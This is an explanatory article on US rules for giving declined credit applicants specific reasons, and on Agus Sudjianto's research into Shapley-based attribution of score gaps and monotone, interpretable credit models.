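# Agus Sudjianto on explaining credit denials: adverse action reasons, monotonicity and interpretable models

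## What US law requires a lender to tell a declined applicant

A US lender that refuses a person credit must give that person the specific reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 statute against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. Both use the term "adverse action" for a refusal of credit, or an unfavorable change to its terms, that triggers the duty to notify. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender also has the technical problem of working out which facts in the application produced the score.

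Suppose a woman applies for a credit card. She paid a bill late last winter and has borrowed most of the limit on her two existing cards. The bank's model estimates her probability of default, the chance that she will fail to repay within a set period, at 20 percent. The bank's cutoff is 10 percent, so it declines her. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for the bank's letter to say that she did not reach its qualifying score, even though that is true.

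Agus Sudjianto has worked on this problem from inside a bank. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) lists him as a co-author in Corporate Model Risk at Wells Fargo. His recent paper with Denis Burakov, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), gives no affiliation for either of them. Model risk staff check whether a bank's models are fit for how the bank uses them. The reasons in a denial letter come from the model, as the score does, so a bank is still in breach if its model predicts default well but yields wrong reasons.

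### The notice and its timetable

Congress added the right to reasons in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, every applicant subject to adverse action has a right to a statement of the specific reasons. Adverse action includes denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend in substantially the amount or on the terms the applicant requested. It does not include refusing further credit to a customer who is already behind on the same account or whose request would exceed a limit the lender had already set.

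The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, sets the deadlines in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days after receiving a completed application, or within 30 days after taking adverse action on an existing account. The written notice must state the action taken, identify the lender and its federal supervisor, and include a standard paragraph on discrimination. It must also either give the reasons or tell the applicant of her right to ask for them, in which case she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

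A letter with no reasons in it can therefore be lawful, but the lender must provide them if the declined applicant writes back to ask. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may meet all of these requirements orally, and a business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks in writing.

### Which reasons count

The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. The Bureau explains how to apply this to a score in its Official Interpretations, published as *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The Bureau's example is "age of automobile". The lender does not have to give a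 set number of reasons, but the Bureau considers more than four unlikely to help.

The bank must therefore tell the card applicant about her heavy use of existing credit limits if that was a main cause of her score, and it may not cite her income if the model did not use it. If she had passed the scoring stage and an employee had then declined her after reading her file, the reasons would have to come from what the employee reviewed.

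A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads only "length of residence" does not learn whether staying longer would have helped.

How is the lender to pick the principal reasons out of a score? The Official Interpretations leave the method open and describe two acceptable ones. In the first, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. An invented scorecard shows how they work:

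| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing credit | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Payment record | 35 | 50 | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 15 |

Use of existing credit comes first when the applicant is compared with those who barely passed, but the payment record comes first when the comparison is with all applicants. Both lists would satisfy the regulation. The difference hardly matters if the letter gives all three factors, but it matters a good deal if the letter gives only one. The lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either named method, though the Bureau does not say how similar they must be.

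The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit report to disclose that fact, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). Listing those factors does not satisfy the ECOA duty, because they explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision.

### Models without points

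Both named methods depend on each factor having its own score. With a traditional scorecard, the lender can read these scores from a table, but many machine-learning models have no such table.

Nair and colleagues describe how a lender usually decides whom to approve. The lender takes records of past customers, which show what it knew about each customer when they applied and whether they defaulted within a given period (1 if they did, 0 if not). It uses these records to fit a model p(x) that estimates the probability of default from an applicant's characteristics x. It approves applicants whose p(x) is at or below the cutoff and declines the rest. In practice the process is often more complicated, and a person may make the final decision.

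Credit models usually add up effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default, rather than in the probability itself. At a 10 percent risk, the odds of default are 1 to 9, and at 20 percent they are 1 to 4. The odds are therefore 2.25 times as high at 20 percent, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81. This puts the card applicant 0.81 log-odds units above the bank's cutoff, and the reasons for denial have to account for a distance of this kind.

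In the simplest models, the log-odds are a sum of separate terms, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_K(x_K), so each characteristic has its own curve, and anyone can look up how much a given value adds to the log-odds. This is one kind of inherently interpretable model, which means its structure shows how each input affects the output without a separate explanation method.

Gradient-boosted trees, the models in Sudjianto's 2026 paper, are harder to interpret. A decision tree sorts applications using a few yes-or-no questions (is more than 60 percent of the card limit in use? was any payment late in the past year?) and assigns each one a number. A gradient-boosted model adds up the numbers from many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Sudjianto and Burakov limit each tree to at most four questions per application. Because each tree combines questions, a late payment may add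 one amount to the estimate for a heavy borrower and a different amount for a light one. "Payment record" then has no fixed number of points to compare with an average.

A lender with such a model can use post-hoc attribution, which assigns parts of a finished model's output to its inputs. Both of Sudjianto's papers use a method of this kind called Baseline Shapley. Machine learning researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model computed. The statute does not use that word, and the closest legal requirement is that the reasons accurately describe the factors scored.

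### The Bureau's two circulars, and their withdrawal

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give accurate reasons, and its failure to understand its own methods is no defense. The Bureau based this on the two purposes that courts and Congress had given for the duty. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason for a denial can improve their credit standing or correct a mistake.

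The Bureau added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations approximate the model and that a lender must be able to validate those approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". This is the closest the Bureau came to Sudjianto's case for interpretable models, but it is a warning about evidence and does not ban other models. Some post-hoc methods are also not approximations. Baseline Shapley can divide a score difference exactly, though there is still doubt about which applicants to use for comparison.

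Regulation B comes with sample letters, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, and the first has a checklist of 23 reasons plus a line for "other". In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders against ticking the nearest box when the true reason is not on the list. If an algorithm turned down an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cut a credit line because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

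Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and they were part of a batch of 67 documents. The Bureau gave three grounds in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025): it now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the compliance burden, it is cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody has a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It also complained that past guidance had often strayed from the statutes, but it did not specifically criticize either circular.

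The Bureau will not enforce or rely on the circulars while its review continues. The circulars never created the lender's duty to applicants, so that duty remains. The Bureau said in its 2023 circular that such documents impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers acting for borrowers and so has a side in these disputes, points out that the statute, the regulation and the Official Interpretations are all unchanged, and that a court may still find a withdrawn document's reasoning persuasive (NCLC, 2025). The texts confirm the first point. The rule against checking the nearest box is in Appendix C, where the Bureau gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references and so must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The accuracy rule is in the Official Interpretations, and the statute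 makes no exception for lenders with complicated software. The withdrawal removed the Bureau's own application of these rules to machine learning, including the footnote on validating explanations.

Regulation B has changed since then, but the notice duty in § 1002.9 has not. According to the law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Bureau published a rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. It removed disparate-impact liability under ECOA, which is liability for a neutral policy that falls disproportionately on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The Bureau's published comments on reasons still read as described above. Opponents have sued to overturn the rule. NCLC reports a case in the federal court for the District of Columbia, and Rouzer (2026),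 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announces another, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Overturning the rule would not change the notice duty.

### Sudjianto's reading of the rules

Nair and colleagues describe the regulations as "not prescriptive" about explanations, except that these must be "clear and well supported". That is a fair description of how lenders may select reasons, since the Official Interpretations expressly decline to require any one method, but it is too loose about which reasons they must disclose. A bank could tell the card applicant that her credit history is short, and that reason could be clear and well supported by the bank's data. But if her heavy borrowing contributed most to the denial and the letter left it out, the bank would still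 have broken the rule against omitting a principal reason.

None of the provisions above requires an interpretable model. A lender may use gradient-boosted trees, or something more opaque, if it can state the principal reasons for a denial accurately. Sudjianto argues that models people can read directly are the safest way to meet that condition, and he has to make that case on technical grounds.

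The 2026 paper keeps closer to the legal text. Sudjianto and Burakov cite the comparisons with near-passing applicants and with all applicants, then note that the official texts "do not specifically address grouped Shapley attribution". Grouping means treating related entries as one, for example a card balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use. A lender may still try the method, but without the assurance that comes with the two named ones, and it would have to argue that its results are substantially similar to theirs. Grouping also makes it harder to give the specific reasons the letter must contain. Sudjianto and Burakov acknowledge that a large attribution to the revolving-credit group does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

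## How a score gap is divided into reasons

The bank must turn the card applicant's score into a short list of facts about her. Nair and colleagues do this by comparison. They choose a reference applicant, a real or constructed person who would pass, and subtract that person's log-odds of default from hers. They then divide this difference, the score gap, among the model's inputs:

f(D) − f(A) = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K

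D is the declined applicant's data, A is the reference applicant's data, f is the model's log-odds, and E_k is the part of the gap attributed to input k. The inputs with the largest positive E_k are the candidates for the letter, and the input with the largest E_k is the leading reason.

### Inputs that act together

A score gap is easy to divide in an additive model. In an invented example, f = −5 + 2u + 0.5d, where u is utilization (the share of her credit limits that an applicant uses) and d is her number of delinquencies (accounts on which she has fallen behind). One applicant uses 90 percent of her limits and has two delinquencies, while a reference applicant uses 30 percent and has none. Utilization accounts for 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units of the gap between their scores, and delinquencies account for 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If the bank's cutoff were an estimated risk of 10 percent, it would approve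 the first applicant, because her estimated risk is just below that.

Adding an interaction term gives f = −5 + 2u + 0.5d + ud. Delinquencies now raise risk more when utilization is high, so the applicant's risk rises to 40 percent and the bank declines her. The new term adds 1.8 to her log-odds and nothing to the reference applicant's. Because it is the product of the two inputs, it cannot be attributed to either alone. The table shows the model's output for both people and for two hybrids, each combining one person's utilization with the other's delinquencies.

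| Record | Utilization | Delinquencies | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 0.3 | 0 | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.9 | 0 | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| Hybrid | 0.3 | 2 | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| Declined applicant | 0.9 | 2 | −0.4 | 40% |

Start from the reference applicant and swap in the declined applicant's values one at a time. If utilization goes first, it adds 1.2 and delinquency then adds 2.8. If delinquency goes first, it adds 1.6 and utilization then adds 2.4. Nair and colleagues average the two orders, which gives utilization 1.8 and delinquency 2.2, and these sum to the gap of 4.0. In symbols, the share of the first of two inputs is

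E₁ = ½[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½[f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

and the second input's share has the same form with the roles exchanged.

Changing the reference applicant can change the reasons. Someone who uses 30 percent of her credit limits and has two delinquencies also passes, at 5.7 percent. The gap between her and the declined applicant is 2.4, and all of it comes from utilization because both have two delinquencies. The leading reason therefore changes from delinquency to utilization, although the model and the declined application are the same.

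### Baseline Shapley and SHAP

Three inputs have six possible orders of swapping, and ten have more than three million. Baseline Shapley averages each input's effect over all of them:

E_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes k, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the log-odds of a hybrid record with the declined applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when k comes first, 1/3 when k comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two orders in which k comes second.

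When Nair and colleagues repeat the formula for credit, they omit the "− 1". This appears to be a misprint, because the contributions in the example above would then add up to 5.4 units when the gap is 4.0. The calculation needs the model's output for 2^K records, about a million for 20 inputs, which they consider practical.

The weights come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the game theory problem of how to share a group's gains among its members. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) named the baseline version and proved that it is the only method that meets a certain list of conditions. For example, an input that the model ignores must get no share, and a change of units must not change the shares. Their proof takes the reference applicant as given, so it supports the way the method divides a score gap but does not help in choosing that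 applicant.

The better-known method is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It uses the same weights as Baseline Shapley but averages the model's output over everyone in the population who shares the applicant's values for the inputs in S, instead of filling in a single reference applicant's values for the inputs outside S. Its shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

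This averaging can give a share to an input that the model does not use. If people who moved recently also tend to pay late, learning that an applicant moved recently changes the average score of people like her, even if the model doesn't use length of residence. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a simple model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the output and still received shares. A bank could not lawfully cite such an input in a denial letter. Some versions of SHAP avoid this problem by drawing the missing values independently of the known ones. They are equivalent to Baseline Shapley averaged over many randomly drawn reference applicants.

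Splitting a joint effect between factors can keep an important one out of the denial letter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a model in which a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the paired factors, so a letter with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure were a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

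Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem either. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking must explain why shares of a score gap are the right measure of a principal reason, because the regulation does not specify that measure.

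### Simulated card applicants

Nair and colleagues tried the method on 50,000 simulated card customers, taking the distribution of each of the ten inputs from credit bureau data. They fitted a neural network to predict default within 18 months and set the cutoff at 25 percent. The reference applicant was a constructed person at the 75th percentile of each input, with a default risk of 1.6 percent.

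One declined applicant had a risk of 29.4 percent. Credit age, the time since a person first took out credit, accounted for about 60 percent of the gap. The number of inquiries (lenders' requests to see the credit record) in the past 12 months accounted for about 31 percent. The delinquency inputs accounted for none of it, because neither the applicant nor the person used for comparison had any delinquencies.

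The applicant scored −0.88 in log-odds against a cutoff of −1.10, a miss of only 0.22, but the gap to the reference applicant is 3.24. More than nine-tenths of the gap that the reasons explain is therefore the distance between a bare pass and an excellent record. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the cutoff instead, because the letter has to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approved her, and because the first of the two methods in the Official Interpretations uses applicants who barely passed. The 2022 method allows such a reference, since the 75th percentile was only an illustration.

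Lenders commonly use a reference point with values at or near the best possible, but Nair and colleagues think a median or another percentile is more reasonable. They also discuss using the nearest point at which the applicant would be approved, which shows her the smallest change she needs to make. That point is uncertain, however, because the bank estimates the approval boundary from data, and it is hard to explain to customers because it differs from one applicant to the next.

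A bank could also choose a reference that differs from the applicant only in things she can change, as Sundararajan and Najmi recommend for loans. This gives more useful advice, but in the case above it would reduce credit age's share of the gap from 60 percent to zero. The bank would then risk breaking the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

### Why correlated inputs go together

Many credit inputs measure nearly the same thing. Swapping them one at a time creates records that rarely occur, such as a person with no late accounts and a large amount past due. The model's output for these records is unreliable because its training data contained few or none like them. Correlation can also split one problem's share of the gap among several inputs. In the case above, the applicant had four card inquiries in 24 months and the reference had none, yet that input received under 6 percent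 of the gap, perhaps because its effect was attributed to the other inquiry count.

Nair and colleagues therefore sorted the ten inputs into groups for balance, credit age, utilization, delinquency and inquiries, and swapped each group as a unit. The first applicant's reasons barely changed, but those of a second declined applicant, whose risk was 85.8 percent, changed considerably. When the inputs were treated separately, the second applicant's largest shares were 31 percent for accounts at least 30 days late, 29 percent for the amount past due, 26 percent for credit age and 17 percent for another count of late accounts. In a letter listing four reasons, three would have been about delinquency. After grouping, delinquency received 76 percent and credit age 30 percent. The two add up to more than 100 percent because balances counted slightly in the applicant's favor.

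Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's share does not generally equal the sum of its members' shares. For the second applicant, the three delinquency inputs receive a total of 4.55 units when treated separately and 4.48 when treated as a group. Credit age goes from 1.57 to 1.79, even though it is a single input in both cases. In *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the lending company Upstart nonetheless describes adding up members' shares to derive reasons from SHAP values.

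### How often the reference changes the leading reason

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference matters. They simulated credit records and set the true default risk themselves, so they could compare a fitted model's reasons with the true model's. They ran the simulation five times with 300,000 records each, fitted gradient-boosted trees, and set the cutoff to decline the riskiest 20 percent. In each run they explained 400 declines, using six groups of inputs: revolving credit (balance, limit and utilization), delinquency, file age, credit seeking, installment debt and public records.

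They compared each declined applicant with 50 passing applicants and averaged the Baseline Shapley shares. All 50 scored within 0.3 log-odds units below the cutoff. They tried two ways of choosing the 50 from this range, either at random or by taking those most similar to the declined applicant. They measured similarity by the number of trees in which the two records end up at the same final branch.

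With randomly chosen comparison applicants, delinquency was the leading reason for 57 percent of declines and revolving credit for 26 percent. The fitted model and the true one gave the same leading reason for 93.2 percent of applicants. Fitting the trees with either of two other software packages gave 94 to 97 percent agreement. Switching from random to similar comparison applicants changed the leading reason in 32 percent of cases, most often from delinquency to revolving credit. In this simulation, a bank's choice of comparison applicants affected its reasons far more than errors in its model did.

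The paper's example of this is one applicant, chosen because the change was especially large. The applicant has an account at least 90 days past due, uses 53 percent of a $30,809 revolving limit, and took out their oldest credit 294 months ago.

| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Revolving balance | $16,229 | $8,176 | $8,089 |
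| Accounts 90+ days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Oldest credit (months) | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| *Share of gap:* delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| *Share of gap:* revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| *Share of gap:* file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| *Share of gap:* other groups | | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references use as much of their limits as the applicant does, so revolving credit explains none of the gap. Only about half of them have any delinquency, and delinquency accounts for more than the whole gap, with favorable entries elsewhere offsetting the excess. The similar references all have a delinquency but use only 27 percent of their limits, so revolving credit ranks first among the reasons. Listing more reasons in the letter would not remove the disagreement, because revolving credit has a negative share against the random references and would not be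 listed.

File age is the second-largest reason when the applicant is compared with the random references, so a letter with two reasons would cite the length of this person's credit history, which is more than 24 years. This happens because the simulation includes a rule that a young file lowers risk when utilization is high. The attribution correctly describes the model, but the applicant would still find the reason absurd.

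Sudjianto and Burakov do not say which set of references a lender should use. The random set is closer to the first method in the Official Interpretations, which does not select applicants who resemble the declined one. A lender that used similar applicants as references could struggle to call its results "substantially similar" if a third of its leading reasons were different.

### Conditional weight of evidence

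The 2026 paper mainly concerns conditional weight of evidence, a measure that needs no passing applicant for comparison. It is the change in the log-odds of default from learning one group of inputs when the rest of the record is already known: W_j = logit P(default | whole record) − logit P(default | record without group j), where logit turns a probability into log-odds. If an applicant's revolving credit figures raise her risk from 10 to 20 percent, they supply 0.81 units of evidence. For the applicant in the table, delinquency supplies 2.01 and revolving credit 1.05, whichever references the bank uses. Sudjianto and Burakov say that this measure is not an adverse action reason. It measures how informative a fact is about default in the population, whereas a reason has to account for the difference between the applicant's score and a passing one. If a record contains the same delinquency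 twice, each copy has zero conditional evidence because the other already provides the same information, although the model may have used either copy to decline the applicant.

### Limits of the 2026 results

The 93.2 percent agreement is probably higher than a bank could expect. The model was trained on the outcomes of all simulated applicants, while a real lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. The simulation also leaves out much of the missing data and month-by-month history in real credit files. Because the fitted model was close to the true one, the study does not show what happens to the reasons when a model is badly wrong. Swapping whole groups keeps balance, limit and utilization consistent, but Sudjianto and Burakov did not check whether the hybrids combined features from different groups in plausible ways, such as a delinquency record and a file age that could occur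 together.

They also used 9,443 real records of home-equity borrowers, with an invented rule that approved half of them. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39 percent of the declines and revolving credit for 32 percent. These data include no actual denial letters and no known true risk to check the reasons against. The 32 percent effect of switching references comes only from the simulation.

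The October paper cites two working manuscripts by Sudjianto on the choice of passing applicants, both dated September 2026. One covers gradient-boosted models, and the other covers neural networks that use monthly credit histories. Neither appears to be publicly available, so outsiders cannot yet check whether they give lenders a rule for choosing.

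## Why Sudjianto wants monotone and interpretable models

Baseline Shapley can divide a score gap exactly and still produce an absurd reason, because the shares depend on what the model has learned. If a model has learned from noisy data that paying off debt raises risk, the reasons will reflect that error. Nair and colleagues therefore want lenders to restrict the model. If credit experts expect the probability of default to move in one direction as an input rises, the model's prediction should move that way for every applicant. They consider this a general requirement for credit models, and write that decisions from models that violate it "will not provide reasonable AA explanations" (AA stands for adverse action).

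### Expected directions of risk

A monotonicity constraint guarantees something about the reasons. Suppose risk never falls as input k rises, and the applicant's k is higher than the reference applicant's.

1. Swapping in the applicant's k changes the log-odds by f(S and k) − f(S), which is zero or more for every set S of inputs already swapped.
2. Every weight in the Baseline Shapley formula is positive.
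3. E_k is therefore a sum of terms that are zero or more, so it cannot be negative.

The same steps show that if the applicant's value is lower than the reference's, the share cannot be positive. A constrained input can therefore appear in the letter only if the applicant did worse on it than the reference. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a credit file more than 24 years old ranked second among one applicant's reasons. If their model had been constrained so that an older file never adds risk, no reference with a younger file could have produced that result.

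Suppose a model without the constraint adds 0.5 to the log-odds for utilization of 30 percent, 1.1 for 60 percent and 0.9 for 80 percent. The card applicant uses 80 percent of her limits and has an estimated risk of 20 percent. Utilization's share is +0.4 against a reference at 30 percent, so the bank may list it. Against a reference at 60 percent, the share would be −0.2, and the letter would not mention utilization. If she pays her cards down to 60 percent of her limits, her estimated risk rises to 23 percent.

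Both explanations are faithful, and both could satisfy Regulation B, which does not require a lender to explain how a factor affected the decision. The argument for the monotonicity constraint is that one purpose of the notice is to help applicants improve their credit standing, and that the bank might not be able to defend such a curve to anyone who asked about it.

Nair and colleagues imposed the constraint on a neural network by penalizing slopes in the wrong direction, checking the result, and raising the penalty until the network passed. They compared it with an unconstrained network by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On 5,000 simulated customers held back for testing, the constrained network scored 0.797 and the unconstrained one 0.787. On the training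 data the unconstrained network scored higher, 0.810 to 0.807, as one would expect if it had fitted some noise.

A single simulated dataset is weak evidence. The same team simulated the link between inputs and default and chose the constraints, the two networks differed in size, and the paper gives no margin of error. The constrained network was also only partly monotone, with constraints on six of its ten inputs (credit age, three measures of delinquency and two counts of inquiries) but none on utilization. Its fitted curve for card utilization was quadratic, a shape that can change direction, so the network could have had the fault in the example above.

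### Step-shaped models

Nair and colleagues also want risk to vary continuously. A decision tree's output jumps at the boundary between two ranges, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can get different scores. Nair and colleagues think no lender could justify that difference to an applicant. Their objection applies to traditional scorecards that sort values into bands and to gradient-boosted trees, although they concede that the jumps may be small when a model adds up many trees.

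This argument is weaker than the one for monotonicity. Even when the score is smooth, two applicants with nearly equal risk can fall on opposite sides of any cutoff, so that one is approved and the other refused. Continuity ensures only that the gap between their scores shrinks as the applicants become more alike. Sudjianto also gives the point less weight in his later work, since his 2026 study with Burakov uses gradient-boosted trees.

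### Models a person can read

Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, include monotonicity among eight characteristics in a template for judging how readable a model is. The others include additivity (separate effects that add up), sparsity (few inputs), smoothness, and whether a person can plot the effects. A model gets four stars for a characteristic it has automatically, three if a developer can easily impose it, two if a developer can impose it only roughly, and one if not at all. It also gets separate ratings for explaining a single case and its overall behavior. Sudjianto and Zhang based these ratings on their own judgment, rated some of their own models, and did not test whether bank staff or applicants understood the results.

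One of those models is GAMI-Net, which Sudjianto developed with Zebin Yang and Aijun Zhang. It consists of many small neural networks whose outputs add up:

f(x) = μ + Σ g_j(x_j) + Σ g_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here μ is a constant, each g_j is a main effect, a curve for one input, and each g_jk is a surface for a selected pair of inputs. Training drops effects that contribute little. It includes a pair only if at least one of the two inputs has its own curve, and it keeps the surfaces from capturing effects that belong in the curves. A reviewer can plot every part and look for a utilization curve that slopes the wrong way.

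This structure also means that calculating reasons takes less computation. The difference between two people on a curve comes entirely from that curve's input, so only the surfaces need averaging over the two orders in which their inputs can be swapped. With 20 inputs and all 190 possible pairs, that takes 760 evaluations of the surfaces instead of about a million evaluations of the whole model. Sudjianto and Zhang nonetheless give GAMI-Net only two stars for monotonicity. A reviewer could see a curve that runs the wrong way but might not be able to enforce the right direction exactly.

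Sudjianto and Zhang's case study used 16,000 home loans from 2004 to 2014. Half were defaults, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the original records. They trained a small network of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Such a network is equivalent to a set of linear formulas, each covering one region of the data. This one had 62 regions, 14 of which held a single record or only one outcome. Sudjianto and Zhang merged the regions into three and fitted a separate logistic regression in each, which raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. Risk was lower for higher credit scores and higher for larger loans relative to the value of the home, as lenders expect.

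The simpler model therefore lost no accuracy on this sample. It did bring back jumps, because a loan that crosses from one region to another is scored with a different formula. The study included no denial reasons and no rival explanation of an opaque model, so it does not test the paper's best-known claim, that opaque models with added explanations "can be more difficult to defend under regulatory scrutiny". In support, Sudjianto and Zhang cite supervisory guidance from 2011, under which banks should evaluate whether a model is conceptually sound, and a 2021 handbook, under which examiners should consider explainability. Neither document prohibits opaque models in the passages they quote, and they describe no case in which an examiner rejected one. The claim is a professional judgment from people who worked in a bank's model risk department.

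Sudjianto also made the case in public on 21 April 2022, four days before the date on the paper with Nair, in an online talk with Scott Zoldi of the credit-scoring company FICO called *Breaking Down "Black Box" AI with Interpretable Models*. Zest AI, a company that sells machine-learning credit models and explains them with Shapley methods, cites the talk in its 2025 white paper *Model Explainability—Re-explained*. It cites both the talk and the paper by Sudjianto and Zhang for the view that a practitioner should understand a model's output just by looking at its equation. The 2021 template is less strict, since it gives good ratings to neural networks that need special software to unpack.

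### Shallow trees

Sudjianto later extended the argument to boosted trees in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024). By then he had moved to H2O.ai, a machine-learning software company, and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. If each tree applies at most two tests to an applicant, every number it assigns depends on at most two inputs. Yang and colleagues add up all the numbers that depend on utilization alone to get a curve, and all those that depend on both utilization and late payments to get a grid. They then move the average of each row and column of the grid into the curves, so that the model can be written in only one way. The result has the same form as GAMI-Net and gives exactly the same scores as the original trees.

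Trees are also easier to constrain, because the training software can reject any split that would put the higher risk on the wrong side. Yang and colleagues tried this on two credit datasets with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. They also limited how many times a curve could jump, then removed the weaker effects.

| Test AUC | Simulated credit applications | 30,000 Taiwanese card clients |
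|---|---|---|
| Two-question trees, unconstrained | 0.754 | 0.774 |
| Two-question trees, constrained | 0.754 | 0.772 |
| Constrained and pruned | 0.753 | 0.772 |
| Best result with deeper trees | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Effects left after pruning | 7 curves, 15 grids | 15 curves, 24 grids |

The differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs (about 0.006 to 0.008), so making the model readable hardly hurt its predictions here. Deeper trees did predict better on a third dataset, of hourly bicycle rentals. A model made up of 39 curves and grids also takes a lot of patience to read.

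Yang and colleagues limit each tree to three questions, because separating the effects of four or more inputs is difficult and sometimes impossible. Sudjianto and Burakov allow four, and the settings they list include no monotonicity constraint. By the standard of the 2024 paper, a person cannot read the model in the 2026 paper, and its reasons depend entirely on Baseline Shapley. Readable models also use Shapley values. Yang and colleagues split each pair's effect equally between its two inputs, and they point out that this is a Shapley value.

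### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Yang and colleagues describe post-hoc explanations as "mere approximations" that may be wrong about the model, and they put SHAP in the same category as LIME. The description is accurate for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's outputs around one applicant and takes the reasons from its slopes. Nair and colleagues point out that this does not work when the declined and reference applicants are far apart. On the utilization curve above, a line fitted between 60 and 80 percent slopes downward. If the line is extended to a reference at 30 percent, it gives utilization a share of −0.5, but the true difference is +0.4.

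A monotone model would prevent the wrong sign but not the wrong size. In the earlier example with an interaction, f = −5 + 2u + 0.5d + ud, risk rises with both utilization and delinquencies. But the slopes at the declined applicant imply a gap of 5.2 from the reference, while the actual gap is 4.0.

Zest AI agrees that LIME is inaccurate but objects to grouping Shapley methods with it, because Shapley methods query the model itself rather than a simplified copy. This is true of Baseline Shapley, but if the model behaves badly, even an exact explanation will reflect that behavior.

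In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax compared unconstrained models with NeuroDecision, a monotone neural network that Equifax sells. In a model of subprime car loans, the unconstrained network gave consumers higher credit scores the more money they had past due. In a model for a European lender, unconstrained XGBoost raised the scores of customers whose loan payments took up more of their income, and the SHAP explanation showed the same pattern. The two European models were almost equally accurate, with Gini coefficients (twice the AUC, minus one) of 0.424 for XGBoost and 0.421 for NeuroDecision.

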